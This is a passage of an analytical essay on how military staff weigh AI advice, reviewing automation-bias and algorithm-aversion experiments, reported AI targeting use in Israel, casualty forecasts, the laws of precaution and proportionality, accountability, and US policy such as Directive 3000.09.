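where S is the staff officer's typical error and M is the machine's. Here w is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so the officer should move four-fifths of the way from 100 to 60 and report 68. If he reports 90, he has moved only a quarter of the way, which is algorithm aversion. If he reports 60, he has copied the machine, which is automation bias, though it does little harm here because the typical error rises only from about 9 to 10. If the machine's typical error were 40, the right weight would be 0.2 and the right answer 92. Copying the machine would then more than double the typical error, from about 18 to 40.

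Researchers have studied simpler decisions, in which people keep or change an answer, or approve or refuse a strike. Their results are useful, but some of the percentages are easy to misread.

### Cadets and civilians with an unreliable adviser

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They had invited 529 and offered a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

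Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also read either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. They saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or switch.

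The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. They measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

Those denominators appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, we would expect about 524 such trials, close to 516. But people can only follow wrong advice in rounds where the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues therefore also ran a statistical model on only those trials, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It put the error rate at 8.3 percent for cadets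 and 18.2 percent for civilians. Both figures are roughly double the first pair, as expected when half the trials are excluded. The second pair is the relevant one for an officer who wants to know how often people will follow a machine that is wrong.

Even the second pair of figures probably understates the risk to someone who starts with the right answer, because it includes trials in which the person was already wrong. If a cadet wrongly calls an aircraft friendly and the AI does too, the cadet has no reason to switch, and the trial doesn't count as automation bias. Cadets had answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly and civilians 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed a correct answer about 10 percent of the time for cadets and 35 percent for civilians. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

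A score of 52 percent on a two-choice question is barely better than guessing. A civilian who is guessing has good reason to switch answers on hearing that an extensively tested system disagrees, so some of the switching that the study counts as bias may have been sensible. However, the gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

Cadets switched about as often for the AI as for the human analyst. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the result also shows how readily cadets believe a claim about testing. An operator who hears such a claim from a vendor should ask what the tests measured.

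### The cadets who "rejected" good advice

The same study reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. It concludes that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but this is doubtful because of how the answers seem to have been coded.

The paper defines following the AI as switching answers to match its advice. Anyone who keeps their first answer when the AI is right therefore seems to count as averse to the AI, even a cadet whose first answer was also right.

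| First answer | AI's advice | Meaning of keeping the first answer | Apparent coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The cadet and the AI agree | Algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Right | The cadet rejects useful advice | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Wrong | The cadet resists a bad suggestion | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | The cadet and the AI share a mistake | Correct rejection |

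According to the paper, the analysis covered trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. With advice that is right half the time, only about half of all trials would contain a contradiction, or roughly 260 for the cadets, but the reported percentages use 516 as the denominator.

The number of "averse" trials supports the same conclusion. About 258 of the 516 trials should have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of them as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets would have turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. It is much more likely that in most of these trials the cadet had already identified the aircraft correctly and saw no reason to change the answer.

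The published totals aren't enough to work out how often people who started with a wrong answer kept it despite correct advice. If cadets were right 77 percent of the time before the advice, about 199 of the 258 already agreed with the AI. Of the 59 who could have benefited from switching, about 30, or half, kept the wrong answer. If time pressure had cut their initial accuracy to 60 percent, 74 of 103, or 72 percent, would have kept it. The same method suggests that civilians kept a wrong answer about 80 percent of the time. Cadets may therefore have used good advice better than civilians did, although the study reports no difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

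The experiment offers fairly good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians. It offers very little evidence about how often either group unreasonably rejected the machine's advice. The researchers could settle that question by publishing separate results for people whose first answer was right and those whose first answer was wrong.

### A replica targeting system in Israel

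*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of soldiers, points towards distrust of AI. The law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants judged simulated strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human analysts. On their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers had left open whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or prefer humans because of worries about accountability.

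Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in a study he conducted with colleagues were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The study found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his summary nor the abstract gives the size of the gap, and a difference of 2 percentage points would matter much less to a headquarters than one of 20.

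Doubt about an AI-recommended strike may be justified, so it is not necessarily algorithm aversion. If human analysts are better at finding legitimate targets, officers should approve a smaller share of the AI's strikes. Officers can also trust the AI less than they trust people and still trust it far too much. In a hypothetical case, they approve 80 percent of the strikes that people recommend and 70 percent of those the AI recommends, when only half of each group deserve approval. Comparing the approval rates can show which source officers prefer, but showing over-trust requires knowing which strikes were sound.

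Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for the effect of civilian harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. An officer may expect less criticism for refusing a strike than for killing a family on a computer's advice, so officers could be more inclined to refuse as the number of civilians at risk rises. The experiment doesn't establish that the participants were thinking this way.

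The study suggests a practical risk in how a staff labels its numbers. An operator who passes on the software's estimate as "the staff's assessment" hides that a machine produced it. If commanders respond as the participants did, they will approve more strikes on the same evidence. The label should name the software and list what the operator personally checked.

### Familiarity, stakes and stated trust

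The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Reliance on AI rose and then fell with greater familiarity. The modelled chance of switching after AI advice was 19 percent for people with the least familiarity, 29 percent at the peak and 22 percent for those with the most.

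Horowitz and Kahn link this pattern to the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate their understanding. But their measure of switching counts changes to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so it doesn't isolate automation bias, and people in the middle may have been more open to advice. The researchers also couldn't assign people a level of familiarity, and those who follow AI news may differ from others in many ways.

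Confidence also affected the results. People were about 1 percentage point less likely to switch after AI advice for each additional practice round they had answered correctly, and 3.5 points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. Both responses are reasonable in principle, since advice is more useful to someone who is unsure of the answer. People switched most often for a human analyst when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when it described testing as incomplete, perhaps because they assumed an unfinished machine was still better than an untrained person.

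Experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre tested whether AI tools, such as one that points out weapons or vehicles in a camera feed, would improve ethical choices in battle. The AI's input made no detectable difference to decisions, though the researchers caution against generalising from this result. People may have ignored the tools, or the effect may have been too small for the experiments to find.

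Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, asked American service members how willing they would be to work with various AI systems. He varied nine attributes of the systems, according to his account for the Modern War Institute. Their willingness depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, according to the version published by Brookings. This kind of survey works well for identifying which features matter to people, but it records what they say they would accept. An officer who says he wants strict oversight may skip it when his unit is under fire.

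The stakes also seem to affect how much people say they trust a machine. Lushenko cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when friendly ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. The comparison with AI forecasts is also loose, because a drone has a human pilot on the ground.

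### Approval in 20 seconds and the loss of Iran Air 655

Some accounts from real wars describe almost the opposite of what the Israeli experiment found. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an April 2024 investigation for which two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one in ten identifications was wrong, but no independent body has audited that figure.

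Israel disputes this account. Its military repeated in September 2026 that trained people make targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, also think the early accounts of approval within seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

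The accounts may be easier to reconcile than they look. If a commander decides that a listing in a database is sufficient, a subordinate needs only a few seconds to confirm that the listing exists. The subordinate could be following that rule without particularly trusting the machine. A time of twenty seconds suggests that the check was shallow, but doesn't show who decided that it should be.

In the best-known disaster caused by distrust of a machine, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Two accidents in 2003 involved too much trust in automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe how failures in the Patriot missile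 system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those accidents more likely.

Individual disasters can't show which mistake is more common, because people remember the crew that overrode a correct system but may never hear of one that overrode a faulty system and held its fire. A simple rule such as "always defer to the machine" or "always trust the crew" would not work, since in these cases each would have prevented one disaster and allowed another.

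### Tempo, orders, task and sample

The number of decisions is one likely reason people behave differently in experiments and in wars. The West Point survey contained ten aircraft and took a median of 12 minutes. The first day of the American campaign in Iran reportedly involved 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

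A team of 20 working around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day would have less than 29 minutes for each. The number of people who checked the targets in Iran isn't public. The careful Israeli method of tracing the phones of a building's former residents could take more than an hour. At an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would require about 42 people working all 24 hours. A smaller team has to reduce the number of targets or check them less carefully, whatever its members think of AI.

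Orders can produce the same behaviour as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame the organisation rather than the operator for the resulting errors. Their participants had no superior waiting for an answer and no standing rule about when to accept the advice. An experiment could add both by giving half the teams a target quota and telling some of them to accept any recommendation above a set confidence score.

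In the experiments, a person sees one case and one piece of advice, but in a headquarters, software has often filtered the cases before anyone looks at them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI moves parts of the judgement into the system and changes how people organise the work. An officer may carefully review all 50 of the software's recommendations and never see a fifty-first building, which the software failed to identify as a school.

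Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't detect *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors may be the more important kind for planners. Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If they relied on the lack of a warning, they made a kind of error that none of these experiments measured.

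Experience with a reliable system can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Their own participants received advice that was right half the time and had no long run of successes to make them complacent. If Lavender was right nine times in ten, as its internal assessment reportedly suggested, an officer who approved everything would usually be right and would get little practice in spotting its mistakes.

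The participants also differ from wartime staffs. The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet been commissioned as officers. The Israeli personnel are closer to the people who approve strikes, but they knew that researchers were studying them, and one reader of the Schneier blog wondered whether this made them more careful. Another reader says the paper found higher approval among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, an officer might approve a machine's recommendation more readily soon after an attack on his country, without trusting the machine any more.

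System records would settle much of the question of how far officers trust the machine. A military could compare how long officers spent on each recommendation, whether they refused it, and whether the target later proved wrong. It could then check whether officers refused recommendations less often on the busiest days. None of these sources reports such a comparison.

### The missing test of casualty forecasts

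No experiment described here asked people to judge a machine's prediction of how many soldiers or civilians would die. The Israeli study comes closest because the expected civilian harm varied between its scenarios, but it tested whether people approved a strike, not whether they believed the right casualty estimate.

Officers may already receive such estimates from AI. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes media reports that the Gospel's output includes the likely number of civilian casualties for each target. How officers treat those numbers is unknown. The aircraft experiments are a poor guide because participants in the easier rounds could check the AI against the picture, while officers can't check a casualty forecast by looking at the plan. Such a forecast is more like the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out of their main comparison because participants couldn't verify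 the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. A commander might therefore stop consulting well-calibrated forecasting software after a single disaster that it had given a 5 percent chance.

A useful experiment would give officers a set of completed exercises whose results they don't know. They would write down their own casualty estimates, see the software's, and then give a final figure. For each officer, researchers could calculate

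weight given to the machine = (final − first) ÷ (machine − first)

and compare it with the weight that the machine's record justified. In the example of 100 and 60 casualties, a final figure of 90 gives a weight of 0.25, against the 0.8 that would have been best. Varying the software's real accuracy would show whether officers notice. Exercise casualties aren't real deaths, so even this would leave some doubt about behaviour in battle.

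### Training that may backfire

Training is the remedy with the most official support. An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel so that they understand a system's limits and are less prone to automation bias. West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. Defense One (2026) says this and other efforts "seemed to work", because the cadets knew more about AI and followed its mistakes less often.

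The comparison can't show that the training caused the difference. The cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality, sex, motivation and skill at the task, and they took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. In the statistical model, people with more background in AI didn't make significantly fewer errors. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, that measure should probably have picked up some of the effect. Military discipline or a habit of checking details could explain the gap equally well. West Point could test whether the AI course reduces errors by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class first and testing everyone before the other half takes it.

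A short course might increase reliance. In the nine-country experiment, people with moderate familiarity switched more than those with almost none. If familiarity itself causes this, an hour-long introduction that leaves soldiers impressed by the software could raise their switching rate towards the 29 percent peak. Training should therefore include cases where the machine is wrong, preferably with enough correct ones that trainees can't pass by rejecting everything. It should also tell operators how accurate they each are without help, so they can decide how much weight to give the software.

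### Explanations and the logic behind a target

The Israeli study is the best evidence for showing people more of the reasons behind a recommendation. According to its abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. One of the blog readers writes that the second experiment showed three points of source data with each strike.

Explanations can lead officers to approve more of a system's recommendations without making them better at rejecting flawed ones. In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Without explanations, officers approve 60 strikes, including 12 flawed ones. With explanations, they approve 75. If the explanations merely reassure them, about 15 of those 75 will be flawed. If the explanations help them spot errors, there may be only three flawed strikes. The approval rate is the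 same in both cases, so to distinguish them, researchers have to include flawed strikes in a study and count how many officers approve.

Explanations can also reveal only so much. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) reports on a paper by two researchers at the Open University of Israel, who argue that access to the raw intelligence doesn't let an officer reconstruct why the software chose a target. The choice may rest on correlations among millions of variables, so three pieces of source data could make a recommendation look well founded without being the reason for it. Kahn and colleagues cite research that both very simple and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make people verify the output independently.

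The staff can learn more from a forecast of losses by changing an input and watching the result than by reading a description of how the software produced it.

### Writing down an estimate first

The easiest remedy is for the officer to record his own judgement before he sees the machine's recommendation. RUSI reports that the Israeli military aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. Such a match is reassuring only if the analyst reached his conclusion separately. If he sees the software's answer first, he may look for reasons to agree with it, and the match is then weak evidence that the target is right.

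Every participant in the West Point experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and saw that answer again before making a final choice. This step may partly explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice, but it may also have made participants reluctant to abandon their own wrong answers. Because nobody took the test without it, the experiment can't show which effect was larger. Repeating the experiment with half the participants seeing the advice immediately would be a simple way to find out.

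In a headquarters, rank could make it harder to revise or challenge an estimate. A commander who announces an estimate of 40 deaths in front of his staff may be embarrassed to raise it to 70, and the operator may hesitate to report a forecast that high. It is better for the personnel officer and the commander to write down their estimates privately, with the main reason for each, and for the operator to run the software without seeing them. The staff can then look for the cause of any large difference. If the officer expected 100 casualties because he had heard about a second enemy battery, and the software predicted 60 without it, they should correct the input before averaging the estimates.

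This check takes perhaps a minute per plan, which is practical when a commander is choosing among three courses of action but much less so when an officer has 1,000 targets to review. In that case, the staff can have people assess a random sample of, say, 50 targets without seeing the software's answer. If they disagree with the machine on 10 of the 50, they would probably disagree on many of the other 950 too, and the headquarters has reason to slow down before striking those.

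## Acting on an estimate and answering for it

A commander who has a sound forecast still has to decide whether to attack. In the hypothetical crossing at the northern bend, the model predicts an average of 27 deaths among 600 soldiers, but it doesn't estimate the value of taking the far bank. If the crossing is only a diversion for a main attack elsewhere, 27 deaths may be too many. If it is the only way to relieve a surrounded brigade, the commander may accept even the one-in-20 chance of 200 deaths.

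He should also ask whether anything the estimate left out would reverse his choice. Suppose crossing at the bend requires shelling the town beside it, which would kill about 15 civilians, while nobody lives near the ford. The model predicted 27 dead soldiers at the bend and 30 at the ford, but that difference of three is no longer a strong reason to cross at the bend.

He also needs a rule for calling off the crossing, and he should set it before the first boat leaves, because it is hard to judge calmly once people are dying. Suppose the battalion takes the far bank in all but the 50 worst of 1,000 simulated runs. A rule to stop at 30 deaths would halt 300 runs, 250 of which would have succeeded with ten more deaths each. A rule to stop at 60 would halt only the 50 that fail. If withdrawing held deaths in those runs to 100 each, the average across all runs would fall from 27 to 22. A rule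 to stop on a report that the enemy's guns have moved would be better still, since the report could arrive before anyone has died.

### Precaution and proportionality

The same two legal duties apply to shelling the town as to an air strike. *Precaution* requires taking feasible care to spare civilians, and *proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Neither duty limits how many of his own soldiers a commander may risk.

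Commanders should consider precaution before proportionality. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that states increasingly go straight to proportionality and accept some civilian deaths instead of taking the slower steps that might avoid them. In the river example, a commander who did this would ask whether 15 civilian deaths are too many for a bridgehead without first asking whether he could get the same bridgehead by using the ford. A collateral damage estimate makes the question about deaths easy to ask because it supplies a number to compare with a limit.

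States don't agree on the wording of the duty to take precautions. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions calls for "all" feasible precautions and for "constant care", but Just Security notes that the American and Israeli definitions contain neither phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers both requirements binding even on states that haven't joined the protocol.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For a suspected militant, these stages roughly correspond to whether the law allows an attack on members of his group, whether he is a member, and whether he is the man in the house. A check at one stage doesn't make up for a missing check at another. An officer who is right about all three may still not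 know who else is in the house.

Under the law, both duties depend on what the commander could reasonably believe beforehand. Proportionality concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, so the actual death toll doesn't determine whether a strike was proportionate. A rule based on results would also give little guidance to a commander, who has to decide before he knows them. Suppose two commanders have equally good evidence that a strike will kill three civilians. One strike kills nobody, and the other kills 30 because a family arrived a minute earlier. Judging by results would mean condemning the second commander for bad luck.

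This standard doesn't protect a commander who avoids finding out the facts. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". Just Security argues that negligence or wilful ignorance can breach this duty. A commander who relied on the software's estimate of three has a weak defence if a drone was overhead and nobody looked at its pictures.

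A system's past errors also affect what a commander can reasonably believe. If it estimates four deaths and 30 people die, he may reasonably treat the error as an accident the first time, but not after the fifth. A system's record can also be a reason to use AI. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that militaries have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions of good and harm whenever possible. If a forecasting tool had a proven record of warning about crowded buildings, a headquarters would have to justify not using it.

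### Who can blame whom

In a hypothetical strike, the software predicts four civilian deaths, but 40 people die. Four groups made decisions that contributed to the error.

| Who | Decision | Possible excuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Had the software treat offices as empty at night | The operator used it on an office full of refugees, which the manual didn't cover |
| Operator | Kept that setting and entered a month-old list of occupied buildings | The designer hid the setting, and the staff supplied the list |
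| Staff | Passed on "four" and left out the range of 0 to 45 | The operator didn't flag the range, and the commander wanted one number |
| Commander | Approved the strike in three minutes | The staff had cleared it, and his superiors had set the pace |

Every excuse in the table is partly true. Criminal guilt usually requires more than carelessness, so a court might find that nobody committed a crime, even though any one of four modest improvements would have prevented the deaths.

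Designers are the easiest to overlook because they made their decisions years earlier. Lubin (2025) points out in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that developers build legal interpretations and value judgements into military software before a war, when the rules on the conduct of war don't yet apply. A seemingly technical setting, such as the assumption that offices are empty at night, determines how many civilians a strike appears to endanger. The software company can answer that the customer supplied the data, as Palantir did after the Minab strike.

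Military officials usually answer such worries by saying that a human makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post that CSET quotes. The commander in the example did make the final decision, but he made it believing that the strike would kill four people. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) question the assumption that such systems merely add to human decisions.

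Dorsey and Moffett stress that relying on AI, even recklessly, doesn't absolve a commander. But they think opaque systems weaken accountability, since nobody can fully explain why the software recommended a target. Lauren Kahn of CSET, writing for Perry World House, is more optimistic. She expects militaries to create rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground and planes crash. The comparison works well for visible accidents, but people will only recognize that a forecast of deaths was ten times too low if somebody counts the dead.

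Blaming the software for civilian deaths can also hide a policy decision. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) argues that some decisions in Gaza might be best seen as grossly reckless or intentional conduct, not as mistakes. If a force authorises strikes that it expects to kill 20 civilians and 20 civilians die, the software hasn't failed, and the people who set that limit are responsible for it.

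One proposed remedy is to name an accountable person for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would stop people from passing the blame, but it could make a scapegoat of a junior officer who had no control over the data or the pace. Also naming the people who approved the software's settings, the data and the time limit would reduce that risk.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

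The proposal for a named person comes from *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways about a gap in American rules. They argue that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected such software because they assume it leaves human judgement intact.

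The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) largely supports them. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that compares two river crossings by predicted deaths is very unlikely to count as a weapon system.

The scope of the Department of Defense directive is less clear for targeting software. Its glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The definition includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets. The directive applies if a missile battery's own computer does this. If a software platform at headquarters does it and sends the coordinates to the battery, whether the directive applies depends on whether the platform is part of the weapon system. The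 directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system".

The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, training in a system's limits, legal review, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests. Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones don't. Reclassifying decision-support software as semi-autonomous would therefore make testing mandatory, but not senior approval.

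The claim of a gap has a reasonable reply. Kahn, who wasn't answering this memo, says that the American policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers the full range of military AI and absolves nobody of responsibility. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles, which refer to the department's AI capabilities in general, state that personnel remain responsible for AI and that each capability will have well-defined uses and be tested within them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that ordinary rules of engagement also constrain the use of AI, although the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI.

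The reply shows that people who use decision-support software are still bound by rules. It is weaker on testing, because a principle that software will be tested doesn't specify who tests a casualty forecast, how accurate the forecast has to be, or who can block its use. A directive could specify all three.

The rules may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical note from a privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No new version seems to be public, and the 2023 text apparently still applies. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for AI, but in a passage about Americans' privacy and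 civil liberties, not deaths in a strike.

If enacted, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would close much of the gap by extending the guidelines to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including operational planning and the choice of weapons. Software that ranks plans by predicted losses would almost certainly be covered. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but worried that restrictions would outlast the weaknesses that justified them.

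Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The Pentagon would then lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

### More lawful targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that AI can make a war much more destructive even if the estimates are accurate, someone answers for each strike and every strike is lawful. The laws of war don't oblige a force to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike everything the law allowed. Software that produces targets quickly removes that last limit.

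Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, which would be 18,250 in a year. If each strike were expected to kill two civilians (an invented figure), attacking every target would kill about 200 civilians a year with the human process and 36,500 with the AI system. No single decision would look worse than before, because the proportionality rule applies to the harm from each attack, not to the total.

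Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. It is most convincing where hatred has already weakened the other reasons for holding back. Dorsey and Moffett offer related evidence, citing about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran to challenge claims about AI's precision. But a total can't show how many people would have died without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without it, or would attack as widely as their human analysts allowed.

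One remedy he and Shany consider is a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that use such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets.

A limit of five expected deaths per strike wouldn't stop any of the 18,250 strikes in the example. The rule based on target value would cut the number to 365 if only 2 percent of the targets were of high value. That rule addresses the worry about scale much better, but Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value. He also warns that stricter limits could encourage defenders to place more fighters and equipment among civilians.

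Both versions have further weaknesses. A fixed number depends on an accurate estimate, and a force that used the phone-based model from Gaza could comply with the rule while bombing full houses. States could also avoid the rule by claiming that an analyst, not the software, had found the target. In the meantime, a headquarters could take the simpler step of adding up the expected civilian deaths from all its strikes each week, so that a commander sees the total he is approving.

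Some arguments for restraint don't depend on numbers. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI treats soldiers' ability to withhold force that the law permits as valuable. An officer with 20 seconds for each target can still refuse, but has little time to find a reason to.

### How decisions change the evidence

Because a battle tests only the forecast for the plan the commander chose, some errors stay hidden longer than others. (The numbers in these examples are invented.)

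Suppose a model predicts 60 deaths at fords and 40 at bridges, when the true figures are 30 and 40. The staff always chooses the bridges, loses about 40 soldiers each time and concludes that the model is accurate. If the model had predicted 30 deaths at fords when the true figure was 60, the staff would have chosen a ford and soon discovered the mistake. Experience therefore tends to correct forecasts that are too optimistic, while a plan whose forecast is too pessimistic may never be tried. A staff can test such plans in exercises. When two plans have nearly equal forecasts, it can also choose the one it has tried less, since it gives up little by doing so.

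A low estimate can encourage people to take more risk. If a new tool cuts the chance of losing an aircraft from 2 to 1 percent per sortie, and the command responds by flying 300 sorties a week instead of 100, its expected weekly losses rise from two aircraft to three, even though the tool works and the forecast is right. A brigade that expects only ten deaths might also lend its smoke and its surgeons to a neighbouring unit. If 25 soldiers then die, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because the brigade carried out a different plan from the one it was based on.

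A prediction that wounded soldiers will probably die can cause deaths that then seem to confirm it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 soldiers a 90 percent chance of dying. Only 50 would die if they had surgery, but the surgeons are short of time and treat others first because of the prediction, so 90 die. The model then looks perfectly calibrated in the hospital's records, and training the next version on those records would preserve the error.

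The model should instead predict each patient's chance of death with and without the treatment. Suppose surgery would cut one soldier's risk from 90 to 50 percent and another's from 20 to 10 percent, and there is time for only one operation. The expected number of deaths is 0.7 if surgeons operate on the first soldier and 1.0 if they operate on the second. Under a rule that puts the patients most likely to die at the back of the queue, they would operate on the second.

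Something similar can happen with civilian deaths. If the staff counts every man killed in a building as a fighter because the building was on the list, its records will appear to confirm both the list and the low estimate.

### A record that others can check

A staff can avoid some of these traps by writing down the forecast before the operation and the result afterwards. The record for the river crossing could fit on one page.

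| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Question | How many of the battalion's 600 soldiers will die within 24 hours at the bend, and how many at the ford? |
| Inputs | Software version, written plans, Monday's map, 5 percent chance that the guns move |
| Estimate | 27 deaths at the bend, 30 at the ford |
| Range | Bend: 10 (70 percent), 40 (25 percent) or 200 (5 percent). Ford: about 30 in nearly every run |
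| Decision | Cross at the ford |
| Reasons | The intelligence officer puts the chance that the guns move at 20 percent |
| Outcome | 34 dead. The guns moved at 2 a.m. |

The commander chose the plan with more predicted deaths, and his reasons show why that was sensible. Without them, someone reading the estimates might think he had ignored the software. The entry about the guns also provides some evidence about the rejected plan, since the model predicted 200 deaths at the bend if the guns moved. After many operations, the staff could calculate a Brier score. An investigator could see what the commander knew when he decided, which is the legal test.

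The software should lock the first six entries when the commander decides, because officers who can edit the reasons after the battle will be tempted to add warnings they never gave. Any correction should appear beside the original.

CSET recommends that units appoint responsible AI officers to document the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. These officers would also report incidents to a higher authority. This has an advantage over the one-page record because someone outside the headquarters would learn of a problem.

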